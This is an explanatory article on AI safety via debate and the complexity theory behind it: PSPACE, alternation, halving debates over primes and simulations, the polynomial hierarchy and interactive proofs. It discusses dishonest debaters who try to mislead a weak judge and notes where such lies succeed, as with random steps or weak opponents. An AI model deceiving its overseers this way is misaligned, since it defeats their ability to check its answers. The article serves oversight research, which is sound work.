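# Debate, interactive proofs and PSPACE: what complexity theory says about AI safety via debate

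## What is AI safety via debate, and what does it borrow from complexity theory?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, usually a person. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that debater. If the honest debater, the one who argues for the correct answer, wins reliably enough, the systems should learn to give correct answers that the judge could not have found alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. They supported it with a result from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

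Debate is meant to help people supervise AI systems on tasks whose answers they cannot judge alone. When people can do a task themselves, such as labelling a photograph, an AI system can learn by copying them. Other tasks are too hard for people to do but easy for them to check. Few people could steer a robot through a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether it did one. Some answers, however, are so intricate that a person would miss their flaws even with an explanation. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but its objection might also contain a flaw, and that flaw would need to be pointed out too, and so on. Irving and colleagues therefore propose that two systems attack each other's arguments until the judge has enough information to decide.

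### The rules of the game

The simplest version of debate has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its chance of winning.

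The judge follows plain-language instructions, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debate is needed only during training. Afterward, a user can stop after step 2 and take the answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that Bali is out because the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they don't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. It shouldn't end just because the judge feels certain, since a judge who had forgotten about the passport would have felt certain after Bob's first move.

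That exchange leaves out a lot, such as the beaches, the weather in February, and Hawaii, which is both warm and inside the United States. Alice isn't allowed to switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska and a debater who changes her answer concedes. The complete case for the best destination is a huge branching tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path through it. Similarly, the best opening move in Go depends on every possible continuation, but a game between two strong players is evidence about which opening is best, and a novice can judge that game by counting the score.

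These rules differ from those of a school debating contest in two ways. Nobody assigns a debater the wrong side, so both can argue for the truth. A debater can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, whereas a school debater loses credit for leaving any of them unanswered. Without this second difference, a short debate could not settle a question that depends on a large tree of arguments.

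### The central claim

The proposal rests on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues call this an empirical matter, to be settled separately for each setting. If the claim holds, they hope for three further results, none of which follows automatically from it. The first is that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The second is that training by self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself, would find something close to that equilibrium. The third is that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures.

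Lying in a debate may be harder than telling the truth, because a lie has to be consistent with the rest of the evidence. Irving and colleagues tried a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is to a judge who cannot see it. Each may reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully points to the cat's green eye, and Bob, defending "dog", calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would show green at the top or bottom of the small rectangle she has drawn around it. Bob now needs another story that fits the surrounding facts, and eventually the dispute narrows to a pixel that Alice can reveal. In informal play, Irving and colleagues found it extremely hard to lie successfully, at least among players who knew the game.

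The one measured experiment in "AI safety via debate" used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and had no human players. The judge was an image classifier that named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six randomly chosen non-blank pixels. When two debaters took turns choosing the six pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Part of that increase comes from an easier task, since the judge had to choose between two digits rather than ten, although the experiment compensated by counting a win for the liar if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. When the liar did not have to commit to one false digit and won on any wrong guess by the judge, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time, which is the fairer comparison with 59.4%. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, so the experiment tested misleading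 selection of true evidence but not false statements.

### Why an algorithm stands in for the judge

No one can prove a theorem about what a person will find convincing, so in the theoretical part of their paper, Irving and colleagues replace the person with an algorithm called H. H reads a statement and returns one bit, true or false. It must run in polynomial time, the usual mathematical stand-in for "quickly", while the debaters have unlimited computing power.

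Because the debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power, any remaining failure must come from the weakness of the supervision. The theory also assumes optimal play, meaning that each debater uses the best possible strategy against the best possible opponent. Under these assumptions, complexity theory already has the terms to describe exactly which questions a weak judge can settle by listening to two strong debaters.

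### How complexity theory measures difficulty

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question that applies to infinitely many inputs. For example, "Is this number prime?" applies to every whole number. Complexity theorists study how the time or memory needed to answer grows with the length of the input, using the worst case at each length.

An algorithm runs in **polynomial time** if its number of steps grows no faster than the input's length raised to some fixed power. The shortest route between two places on a map, for example, can be found in polynomial time. The class P contains every decision problem that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. By contrast, looking for a number's factors by trying every smaller number in turn takes exponential time, because each binary digit added to the input doubles the work. A number only 60 binary digits long is larger than the age of the universe in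 seconds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

**NP** is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof, called a witness, that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The jigsaw puzzle in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* illustrates this, since it may take a painstaking search to solve but only a glance to check. The name stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "not polynomial".

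**PSPACE** is the class of decision problems that an algorithm can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the input length, however long the calculation takes. The usual example is deciding who wins from a given position in a board game, provided the board can be any size and the game must end after a reasonable number of moves. A program can try every line of play in turn, reusing the same memory for each, so it needs little memory even though it may take an enormous amount of time. A win has no obvious short witness. Aaronson notes in *P ?= NP* (2017) that to prove White wins at chess, one would have to specify White's reply to every possible line of play by Black.

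**EXP** is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Quanta Magazine's *A Short Guide to Hard Problems* (2018) gives chess on a board of any size as its example. Chess appears in both classes because its difficulty depends on how long games may last. If they may last exponentially many moves, the memory-saving method above no longer applies, and Aaronson notes that perfect play then provably takes exponential time.

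**NEXP** is to EXP as NP is to P. Its problems have witnesses that may be exponentially long, and checking them may take exponential time. A NEXP problem is like a jigsaw whose box holds only a few lines of instructions for cutting an astronomical number of pieces, so many that no one could even look over the finished puzzle.

The five classes nest inside one another:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP

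The symbol ⊆ means that every problem in the class on the left is also in the class on the right. P lies inside NP because a checker that can solve the problem by itself can ignore the witness, and EXP lies inside NEXP for the same reason. NP lies inside PSPACE because a program can try every witness one at a time, reusing the same memory. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a machine with m bits of memory has only 2 to the power m possible states, so after that many steps it has either finished or begun to repeat itself.

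### What is proved and what is only believed

Whether these classes differ is a question about upper and lower bounds. An upper bound is a method that shows a problem can be solved with a given amount of resources. A lower bound is a proof that no method can do better. For example, a method that sorts n names in roughly n log n steps gives an upper bound for sorting. *Classifying Problems into Complexity Classes*, a survey chapter, calls this "only half of the problem", because proving that no faster method exists is notoriously difficult. People often find faster methods unexpectedly. In 1968, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.81 steps, although the task seems to require about n³.

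Lower bounds are known for two pairs of classes on the chain. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed in the 1960s that P is strictly smaller than EXP. If a polynomial-time program could always predict whether any given program will halt within 2^n steps, someone could write a program that runs this predictor on itself and does the opposite, halting at once if the prediction is "keeps running" and looping forever if it is "halts". The prediction would be wrong, so no such fast predictor exists. Exponential time is enough to find the answer, by running the program for 2^n steps. Stephen Cook later proved a similar theorem for problems with witnesses, which separates NP from NEXP.

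Nearly every complexity theorist believes that P is smaller than PSPACE, which is the separation that matters most for debate, but no one has proved it. P is known to differ from EXP, so at least one of the inclusions from P to NP, from NP to PSPACE and from PSPACE to EXP must be strict, but nobody knows which. Aaronson cites two polls by William Gasarch on whether P equals NP. In 2002, 61 respondents thought the classes were different and 9 thought they were equal; in 2012 the count was 126 to 9. If P differs from NP, it also differs from PSPACE. If P equals PSPACE, a fast judge could solve every PSPACE problem alone and would not need the debaters.

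Another tool is the **oracle**, which *Oracles and relativization* (Mayr, 2023) defines as a black box that solves a problem. An algorithm with an oracle can query it and get the answer in a single step, without any information about how the answer was produced. Later theoretical work on debate uses oracles to represent human judgment, which people can consult but cannot write down as a program.

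### The ladder from supervised learning to debate

Irving and colleagues use these classes to compare ways of training an AI system by what each could achieve with H as the only source of feedback. In the table, q is the question, ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all".

| Statements made to the judge | What the system can decide | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
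| One | ∃x. H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Two-round game |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Debate of variable length |

In supervised learning, people supply the answers and the system learns to reproduce them. It can smooth out their careless mistakes, but otherwise it cannot go beyond what they could have answered directly. In reinforcement learning, a person only has to score the answers the system proposes. The system searches for an answer the person accepts, so a capable enough system can solve problems the person could not, as long as the person can recognise a good solution.

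Debate adds an opponent, Bob. Alice picks x to make H answer yes, then Bob picks y to make it answer no, so Alice is guaranteed to win only if H still answers yes for every y. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all", which moves the game up the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes between NP and PSPACE. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play lets H decide every problem in PSPACE.

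Irving and colleagues warn that these arguments are "analogies only", since they do not expect any practical learning algorithm to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude more modestly that, in principle, a weak judge need not hold the trained systems back, and the limits would come from the models' capacity and how well people can train them. Even this conclusion assumes that the judge, H, never makes a mistake. Their list of future work begins with this gap in the theory, which assumes that judges are "limited but free of error" and that debaters have unlimited computing power.

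## Why can a fast judge of two optimal debaters decide every problem in PSPACE?

Two players who take turns can settle a question about an enormous tree of possibilities in one short game. A program with a small memory can settle the same question by searching the tree, if it has enough time. Debate matches PSPACE because these two methods can decide exactly the same problems. Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer proved this equivalence decades before anyone proposed debate as a way to train AI systems.

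### Alternating computation

An ordinary computer program has one possible next step at every point. A nondeterministic machine, the theoretical kind used to define NP, may have several, and it accepts an input if at least one sequence of choices ends in acceptance. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer's *Alternation* (1981) added a second kind of choice. Each configuration of the machine, meaning a complete snapshot of its memory and its place in the program, is either existential or universal. An existential configuration leads to acceptance if at least one of its possible next configurations does, and a universal one only if all of them do.

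This machine works like a program that starts a separate copy of itself for each possible next step and waits for their results. At an existential configuration at least one copy has to succeed, and at a universal configuration every copy does.

Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2006) presents it as a game. Player 1 picks the next step at existential configurations, player 2 picks it at universal ones, and player 1 wins if the machine ends up accepting. The machine accepts an input exactly when player 1 has a winning strategy, a way to win whatever player 2 does. In a debate, Alice is player 1 and Bob is player 2.

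Chandra and colleagues proved that alternating polynomial time equals PSPACE. An alternating machine that runs for polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary machine can solve with polynomial memory. Similarly, an alternating machine with polynomial memory can solve exactly the problems in EXP. The PSPACE result does not settle whether P equals PSPACE, because nobody knows how much faster alternating time is than ordinary time.

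*Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005), a retrospective on Stockmeyer's work, describes a game in which two players take turns writing down bits for polynomially many steps. A fixed polynomial-time judge then reads the bits and names the winner. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-complete, which means that the problem is in PSPACE and that a polynomial-time program can translate every other PSPACE problem into it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues used this same game as their model of debate.

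A debate stays within PSPACE because it must end after polynomially many statements. Checkers, like chess, is harder when games may last longer. Played on boards of any size, checkers would be PSPACE-complete if the rules capped the number of turns at a polynomial in the size of the board. The actual rules have no such cap, and Fortnow reports that J. M. Robson proved in 1984 that the game is EXP-complete, so no polynomial-time program can always determine the winner.

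### A formula played as a debate

The simplest PSPACE-complete problem to play as a debate is the quantified Boolean formula. It is a logical formula whose variables can each be 0 (false) or 1 (true), and "there exists" or "for all" governs each variable. Here is a small one:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)

The question is whether there is a value of x such that, for every value of y, some value of z makes all three bracketed conditions true.

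Alice argues that the formula is true and Bob argues that it is false. Unlike in the general debate game, the two sides are fixed in advance. Alice chooses the variables that follow "there exists", and Bob chooses the one that follows "for all". So Alice picks x, Bob picks y, and Alice picks z. The judge puts the three values into the formula and checks the conditions. Alice wins if all of them hold. There are only eight possible debates:

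| x (Alice) | y (Bob) | z (Alice) | x or y | y or z | not y or not z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | true | false | true | Bob |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | true | true | true | Alice |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | true | true | true | Alice |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | true | true | false | Bob |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false | false | true | Bob |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | false | true | true | Bob |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | true | true | true | Alice |
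| 0 | 1 | 1 | true | true | false | Bob |

Alice can always win, so the formula is true. She opens with x = 1, which makes the first condition true whatever Bob does. The other two conditions together require y and z to be different, so after Bob picks y, she picks the opposite value for z. If she opens with x = 0 instead, Bob can answer y = 0, which makes the first condition false, and she loses whatever value she picks for z.

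The order of the moves matters because Alice wins the original game by responding to Bob's choice of y. If she had to choose z before Bob chose y, Bob would copy her z and break one of the last two conditions. So the formula "∃x ∃z ∀y", with the same three conditions, is false.

One of the two debaters always has a winning strategy, because the game has no draws and must end. If Alice has no winning first move, Bob can keep finding good replies to her moves until the judge decides. So Alice can force a win if the formula is true, and Bob can if it is false. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definition of a debate, which requires that the honest debater can force the correct outcome against any strategy the dishonest debater tries.

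### Why debate cannot go beyond PSPACE

The proof that debate equals PSPACE has two parts. The first shows that an ordinary program with polynomial memory can work out who wins any debate, so debate can't solve anything outside PSPACE. The second shows that every problem in PSPACE has a debate that solves it.

The first proof uses a depth-first search, which follows one line of play to its end, then backs up and tries the next. For the formula above, a program could start with x = 1, y = 0, z = 0 and find that Bob wins. It then changes only the last choice, to z = 1, and finds that Alice wins. Since Alice chooses z, she wins whenever x = 1 and y = 0. The program records this and erases the rest. Next it tries x = 1, y = 1, z = 0 and finds that Alice wins. Both of Bob's replies to x = 1 lose, so the formula is true, and the program can stop after looking at three of the eight debates.

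This is the memory-saving method described earlier for board games. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 (about 10^30) possible debates, but the program only has to store the debate it is examining, which takes 100 bits, and a short note for each variable recording what it has found so far.

The same method works for any debate with a polynomial-time judge. The program needs room for one transcript, a note for each statement, and whatever memory the judge uses. The transcript has polynomial length because it contains polynomially many statements, each of polynomial length. The judge can fill only polynomial memory in polynomially many steps, so the whole search fits in polynomial memory. Chandra and colleagues prove their version in the same way, with a machine that stores only the configuration it is visiting and a record of its place in the tree.

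Irving and colleagues head their section on complexity theory "DEBATE = PSPACE", but they prove only one direction. They show in Theorem 1 that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answers. Debate might still solve even harder problems. The search argument shows that it can't, because a polynomial-time judge in a debate of this kind can only decide problems in PSPACE, even if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

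### Why debate reaches all of PSPACE

The second proof has to turn any problem that a program can solve with polynomial memory into a short debate, even if the program runs for exponential time. This is hard because a record of everything the program did would then be far too long for the debaters to write down or the judge to read.

Suppose a complete snapshot of a program takes m bits. As explained earlier, the program finishes within 2^m steps if it finishes at all. We can have it clear its memory just before accepting, so that there is only one accepting snapshot. The program then accepts its input exactly when the starting snapshot leads to the accepting snapshot within 2^m steps.

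The key idea comes from Walter Savitch, who used it in 1970 to show that an ordinary machine can simulate a nondeterministic one using at most the square of the nondeterministic machine's memory. To check whether snapshot a leads to snapshot b within t steps, the ordinary machine looks for a midpoint c such that a leads to c within t/2 steps and c leads to b within t/2 steps. It checks each half the same way until only single steps remain.

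Written out directly, this idea produces a formula that is far too long. Let R(a, b, t) stand for "a leads to b within t steps". The obvious way to write the midpoint rule is:

R(a, b, t) = ∃c: R(a, c, t/2) and R(c, b, t/2)

This contains two copies of R, and each of those contains two more, so after m halvings there are 2^m copies. The solution is to use "for all" so that one copy can cover both halves:

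R(a, b, t) = ∃c ∀(p, q) in {(a, c), (c, b)}: R(p, q, t/2)

The pair (p, q) can be either the first half or the second half, and the formula must hold for both. Each halving now adds only about m symbols, so with m halvings the total length is about m², which is polynomial. After the last halving, R(p, q, 1) only requires checking that q equals p or follows from it in one step. Fortnow credits Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer with using Savitch's technique to prove that deciding quantified Boolean formulas is PSPACE-complete.

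In the debate version, Alice claims that the program gets from a to b within t steps. She names a midpoint, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single step remains, which the judge checks.

If Alice's original claim is true, she can name the snapshot the program really passes through. Both halves are then true, so she defends a true claim whichever one Bob picks. She can do this every round, so the single step at the end is correct and she wins. If her original claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names. Bob picks a false half every round, so the single step at the end is false and he wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues sketch this halving debate in a footnote, without turning the problem into a formula first.

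Suppose a snapshot takes 100 bits. The program might run for up to 2^100 steps, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. The debate takes only 100 halvings. Alice writes 100 midpoints of 100 bits each, or 10,000 bits, and Bob answers each with one bit. The judge then checks one step of the program.

Irving and colleagues prove their theorem in two sentences by citing the textbook result that every PSPACE problem has a formula of this kind. The polynomial-time judge H evaluates the formula once the debaters have filled in the variables. The theorem lets us choose a judge to suit the problem, and here the judge must be able to recognise a valid step of the program. It does not show that a given judge, such as a particular person, could settle every PSPACE question as it was originally asked. A fast judge who asks random questions can also decide every PSPACE problem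 with a single untrusted debater, but the proof is quite different.

### Counting primes with one test

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the example of counting the primes below a large number. Checking whether one number is prime takes polynomial time, but counting the primes by testing every number takes exponential time.

There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must then say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven. Bob points to a half where her count is wrong, and she splits that half in the same way. The debate might go like this:

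| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Bob points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5 and declares Bob the winner.

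Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she would still have given a wrong count. If the true counts for two halves add up to six and hers add up to seven, at least one of hers is wrong. If her two counts don't add up to her total, the judge notices immediately. If she had said six at the start, she could have given the true count at every split, and Bob would have had no wrong count to attack.

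A debate over the number of primes below 2^100 halves the range 100 times. Alice and Bob need to know the true counts, but the judge only adds pairs of numbers and runs one primality test. Without debaters, the fastest known method takes roughly 2^50 steps, or about 10^15, according to the formula Irving and colleagues cite.

The same kind of debate works for averages. Debaters disputing the average of a million measurements would reach a single measurement after about 20 halvings. Irving and colleagues point out that the debaters must also be able to work out the average of each smaller group and describe the group in a way a human judge can understand. Describing the groups is easy for numbers in order, as in the prime example.

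They write that counting problems of this kind are in the class #P (pronounced "sharp P") and that #P is strictly inside PSPACE. The second claim is a slip, because nobody has proved that counting is strictly easier than PSPACE.

Fortnow defines #P as a class of functions that return a number, such as how many solutions a problem has. PSPACE contains only yes-or-no problems, so the usual comparison is with P^#P, the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with an oracle for counting. P^#P lies inside PSPACE, because a program can go through all the candidates one at a time and keep a running total. But a proof that P^#P is strictly smaller than PSPACE would also prove that P is strictly smaller than PSPACE, since P lies inside P^#P, and complexity theorists have been unable to prove that. The slip doesn't affect the theorem about debate, which requires only that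 the counting problem can be solved in PSPACE.

### Checking a long simulation

Halving also works for a simulation that moves forward one step at a time, such as a model of a physical system. Suppose each step follows fixed rules, the judge can check any single step, and the system's state at any moment has a reasonably short description. Alice claims to know the state after 1,024 steps.

Alice also gives the state halfway through, after 512 steps. Bob points to the first half if that state is wrong, and to the second half if it is right but her final state is wrong. Either way, the disputed half begins with a state they agree on and ends with one that Bob says is false. Alice then gives the state at the midpoint of that half.

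Suppose a simulation has 1,024 steps, and every state Alice gives is correct up to step 700 and false after that. Her midpoints are at steps 512, 768, 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 702 and 701. After these ten halvings, Alice and Bob agree about the state at step 700 but disagree about step 701. The judge applies the rules once to the state at step 700 and sees who is right. Doubling the length of the simulation adds one halving, so about a million steps take 20.

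Irving and colleagues conclude more generally that debaters can shorten arguments that seem to be long because each step depends on the one before. The debaters state what the first half of the argument establishes, then choose which half to examine. The judge has to follow much less of the reasoning behind the answer, although the amount of reasoning stays the same.

This method fails if the steps are random. Suppose a coin toss at each step of a simulation moves a marker up or down one place, and Alice claims that after 1,024 tosses the marker has moved up 1,024 places. Every toss would have to come up heads, which has a probability of 1 in 2^1024. But whichever step Bob picks, Alice can say that the toss came up heads, which is plausible for a single toss, so Bob has no false step to show the judge.

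In this example, Bob could point out that the proportion of heads is far too high. Irving and colleagues consider such objections, but they don't believe one is available for every misleading simulation. Bob could also present a different plausible history that leads to a different conclusion. This would show that a single history can't settle the question, but a dishonest debater could use the same tactic against a reasonable history.

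The theorem still holds for random simulations, because the question can include the random numbers for every step, or the seed that generates them. The simulation then has only one correct history, and the judge can check any step of it. But the debaters would have to work out exactly what happens with those numbers. Irving and colleagues think that real AI systems probably couldn't learn to do this, especially when small changes have large effects, as they do in weather. They leave open the problem of finding a more natural debate for random simulations.

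### Why one line of play can stand for the whole tree

In the prime-counting debate, the judge can check Alice's total for the whole range by testing one number, because Bob chooses which number. If her total were wrong, Bob could lead the debate to a number she had miscounted. So if he plays optimally and still ends up at a number she counted correctly, her total was right. Testing a number picked at random would give the judge very little evidence about the total.

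The judge relies on the debaters having searched the rest of the tree, and the transcript doesn't show whether they have. In the formula from earlier, suppose Alice opens with x = 0, Bob replies with y = 0, and Alice finishes with z = 1. The judge correctly finds that the first condition fails and rules for Bob. But the formula is true, so this is the wrong answer. Alice would have won if she had opened with x = 1.

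Only the honest debater has to play well for the judge to reach the right answer, because a winning strategy works against every opponent. But the judge doesn't know in advance which debater is honest, so both must be able to play well.

A weak debater can fail badly in a long debate. Suppose Alice claims one prime too many and, at each split, puts the whole error in one half. If Bob picks the other half even once, Alice can tell the truth from then on and win. If he chose at random in the debate about the primes below 16, he would find the error with probability 1/16. If he chose the right half 99% of the time at each split, and his mistakes were independent, he would catch a false count of the primes below 2^100 only about 37% of the time, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37.

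Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system will achieve optimal play. They hope that debaters who come close will still try to be honest, even if they sometimes miss an argument, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

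## What does each extra round of debate add?

Every extra statement gives a weak debater another chance to make a mistake, so it matters how many statements a question needs. If the number is the same for questions of every length, complexity theorists expect each additional statement to let the judge decide more problems, although no one has proved this. To cover all of PSPACE, the number almost certainly has to grow with the length of the question.

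### The levels of the hierarchy

The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by how often "there exists" and "for all" alternate in their definitions. A problem is at level n if a debate with n polynomial-length statements can settle it, with a polynomial-time judge, H, reading them all. Each level has two versions, Σₙ ("sigma n"), where Alice speaks first and argues for "yes", and Πₙ ("pi n"), where Bob speaks first and argues for "no".

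| Statements | Alice opens | Class | Bob opens | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | H(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x. H(q, x) | Σ₁ = NP | ∀x. H(q, x) | Π₁ = co-NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) | Σ₂ | ∀x ∃y. H(q, x, y) | Π₂ |
| n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … | Σₙ | ∀x₀ ∃x₁ … | Πₙ |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … | PSPACE | ∀x₀ ∃x₁ … | PSPACE |

The table in Irving and colleagues' paper covers only the debates that Alice opens. The class co-NP mirrors NP, with short proofs for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers. Level 3 contains both versions of level 2, because the judge can ignore the first or the last of three statements. Each higher level likewise contains both versions of the level below it.

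Oracles give another way to measure what each extra statement adds. If the judge had an oracle for NP, which solves any NP problem in one step, Alice could settle exactly the problems in Σ₂ with a single statement. Letting Bob reply therefore adds as much power as giving the judge that oracle. Letting Alice then answer Bob adds as much as giving the judge an oracle for Σ₂ instead, and so on.

### A debate about the smallest circuit

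A logical circuit is a network of simple operations, or gates, that turns input bits into an output bit. Circuit minimisation asks whether some circuit with at most k gates computes the same function as a given one. This problem is in Σ₂, so the debate takes two statements. Alice writes down a circuit with at most k gates, and Bob writes down an input on which he claims the two circuits disagree. The judge runs both circuits on that input, and Alice wins if the outputs match.

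The circuit "(a and b) or (a and c)" has three gates, and the question is whether two gates can compute the same function. Alice offers "a and (b or c)". Bob loses because the two circuits agree on all eight inputs he could choose. If the question were whether one gate is enough, Alice might offer "a and b". Bob would then answer a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, where the original outputs 1 and hers outputs 0.

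A circuit with 100 input bits has 2^100 possible inputs. If only Alice spoke, the judge would have her smaller circuit but no known fast way to check that it agrees with the original on all of them. With Bob's reply, the judge has to check only one input.

The opposite question, "Is this circuit already the smallest?", is in Π₂. Bob argues that it isn't, so he goes first by proposing a smaller circuit, and Alice looks for an input on which the two circuits give different outputs.

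The number of statements a question needs also depends on the judge. Irving and colleagues point out that two statements are enough to find the best holiday destination if the judge can rank any pair of places, because Bob can always beat a poor suggestion with a better one. A judge who overlooks something, such as the passport in their example, needs a longer debate.

### Who speaks last

If Bob had to name his input before seeing Alice's circuit, Alice could offer a circuit with no gates that always outputs whatever the original outputs on that input. She would always win, and the judge would learn nothing. When the number of statements can grow polynomially, the order no longer affects which problems debate can solve, because adding a statement that the judge ignores changes who opens or who closes.

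In practice, moving last can be a large advantage. In six-pixel games from the experiment with handwritten digits, the honest debater won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first, if the liar did not have to commit to one false digit. When the liar did have to commit, the honest debater won 90.4% moving second and 87.4% moving first. Irving and colleagues explain that in this game the second player can use any winning strategy of the first by ignoring the previous move.

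Three remedies have been suggested for the advantage that speaking order can give one debater. The debaters could play two games and swap the order, which doubles what the judge has to read. The judge could give the disadvantaged side a few points, as Go does for the player who moves second, but then judges would have to produce scores instead of naming a winner. Or both debaters could speak at the same time.

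Having both debaters speak at the same time makes the game fair but probably weakens a short debate. In the circuit example, if no smaller circuit exists, Bob would need a single input on which every circuit Alice might write gives the wrong output. No such input exists, because a circuit with no gates can always output 0 or always output 1, and one of these two is right on any given input. The problems that one simultaneous exchange can decide form the class S₂P, which contains NP and lies inside both Σ₂ and Π₂.

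### What a collapse would mean

No one has proved that any two levels of the hierarchy differ. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, because if P equalled NP, every level would equal P. If two neighbouring levels were equal, every level above them would equal them too, which complexity theorists call a collapse.

Suppose every three-statement debate had a two-statement replacement, perhaps with a different judge. In a four-statement debate that Alice opens, Bob opens the three statements that follow her first. Replacing those three with two leaves a three-statement debate, which has a two-statement replacement of its own. Repeating these steps would shorten a debate of five statements, or fifty, to two. This would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its second level, but most researchers don't believe the hierarchy collapses at all.

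The hierarchy would collapse if debates of some fixed length could solve every problem in PSPACE. Deciding quantified Boolean formulas is PSPACE-complete, so if k statements were enough for that problem, they would be enough for everything in PSPACE, including every level of the hierarchy. The hierarchy would also collapse if debates of a fixed length could solve all counting problems, because Seinosuke Toda proved that a fast program with an oracle for counting can solve every problem in the hierarchy.

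If P equals NP, a polynomial-time judge could decide any debate with a fixed number of rounds without the debaters, but might still need them to reach PSPACE. The proof replaces the rounds one at a time with polynomial-time computations, and each replacement may make the remaining statement longer. If each one squared the length, ten replacements would turn n into n^1024, which is enormous but still polynomial. If the number of rounds grew with the length of the question, an n-bit question could require n replacements. The length would then reach n^(2^n), which is too long for a polynomial-time judge to read.

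### Trading rounds for longer statements

Debaters can save some rounds by saying more in each one. In the debate over the number of primes below 2^100, Alice split the disputed range in half each time. She could instead split it into more parts and give a count for each, and Bob would still point to one wrong count.

| Parts in each split | Splits needed | Counts Alice writes per split |
|---|---|---|
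| 2 | 100 | 2 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,024 |
| About 1 million | 5 | About 1 million |
| About 10^15 | 2 | About 10^15 |

The judge has to add up all the counts, so the last row is infeasible. If the number of splits stays fixed, the number of counts grows exponentially with the length of the numbers. Even if statements can be polynomially long, the number of splits must still grow almost in proportion to the number of bits.

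A debate's power depends on who chooses each bit as well as on the number of bits. Alice could write 100 bits in a row, or she and Bob could take turns writing one bit each until they have 100. Both games have 2^100 possible transcripts. But the first kind of game can only decide problems in NP, because it only tests whether a winning string exists for Alice, while the second kind can decide every problem in PSPACE.

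A few rounds of debate add nothing to what a fast program can do alone if each statement is very short. For example, a debate over whether White can force mate in two moves takes three statements: White's move, Black's reply and White's mating move. On an n-by-n board, each player has only polynomially many moves to choose from, so a fast program can try every sequence without debaters.

### Why two messages are enough in an interactive proof

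In an interactive proof, a fast verifier who can toss coins questions one powerful but untrusted prover. The University of Washington lecture notes *Interactive Proofs and Arthur-Merlin Games* count each one-way message as a round, so rounds can be compared with statements in a debate. László Babai proved in 1985 that two messages are enough to prove anything that a larger fixed number can. He and Shlomo Moran later showed that the number of messages can be halved even when it grows with the size of the input.

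Changing the order of the messages can reduce their number. Suppose the prover sends 10 bits, and the verifier then tosses coins to choose a test. By repeating the test with fresh coins and taking the majority result, the verifier can make the chance that any particular false message passes at most one in a million. There are only 1,024 possible messages, so the chance that the coins let even one false message through is at most about 0.1%. Fu's *Interactive Proof System* gives this argument for the general case. The verifier can therefore toss the coins first and show them to the prover, who will almost never find a false message that passes. The prover's message now comes right before the prover's next one, so the two can merge. A few more swaps leave one message from each side.

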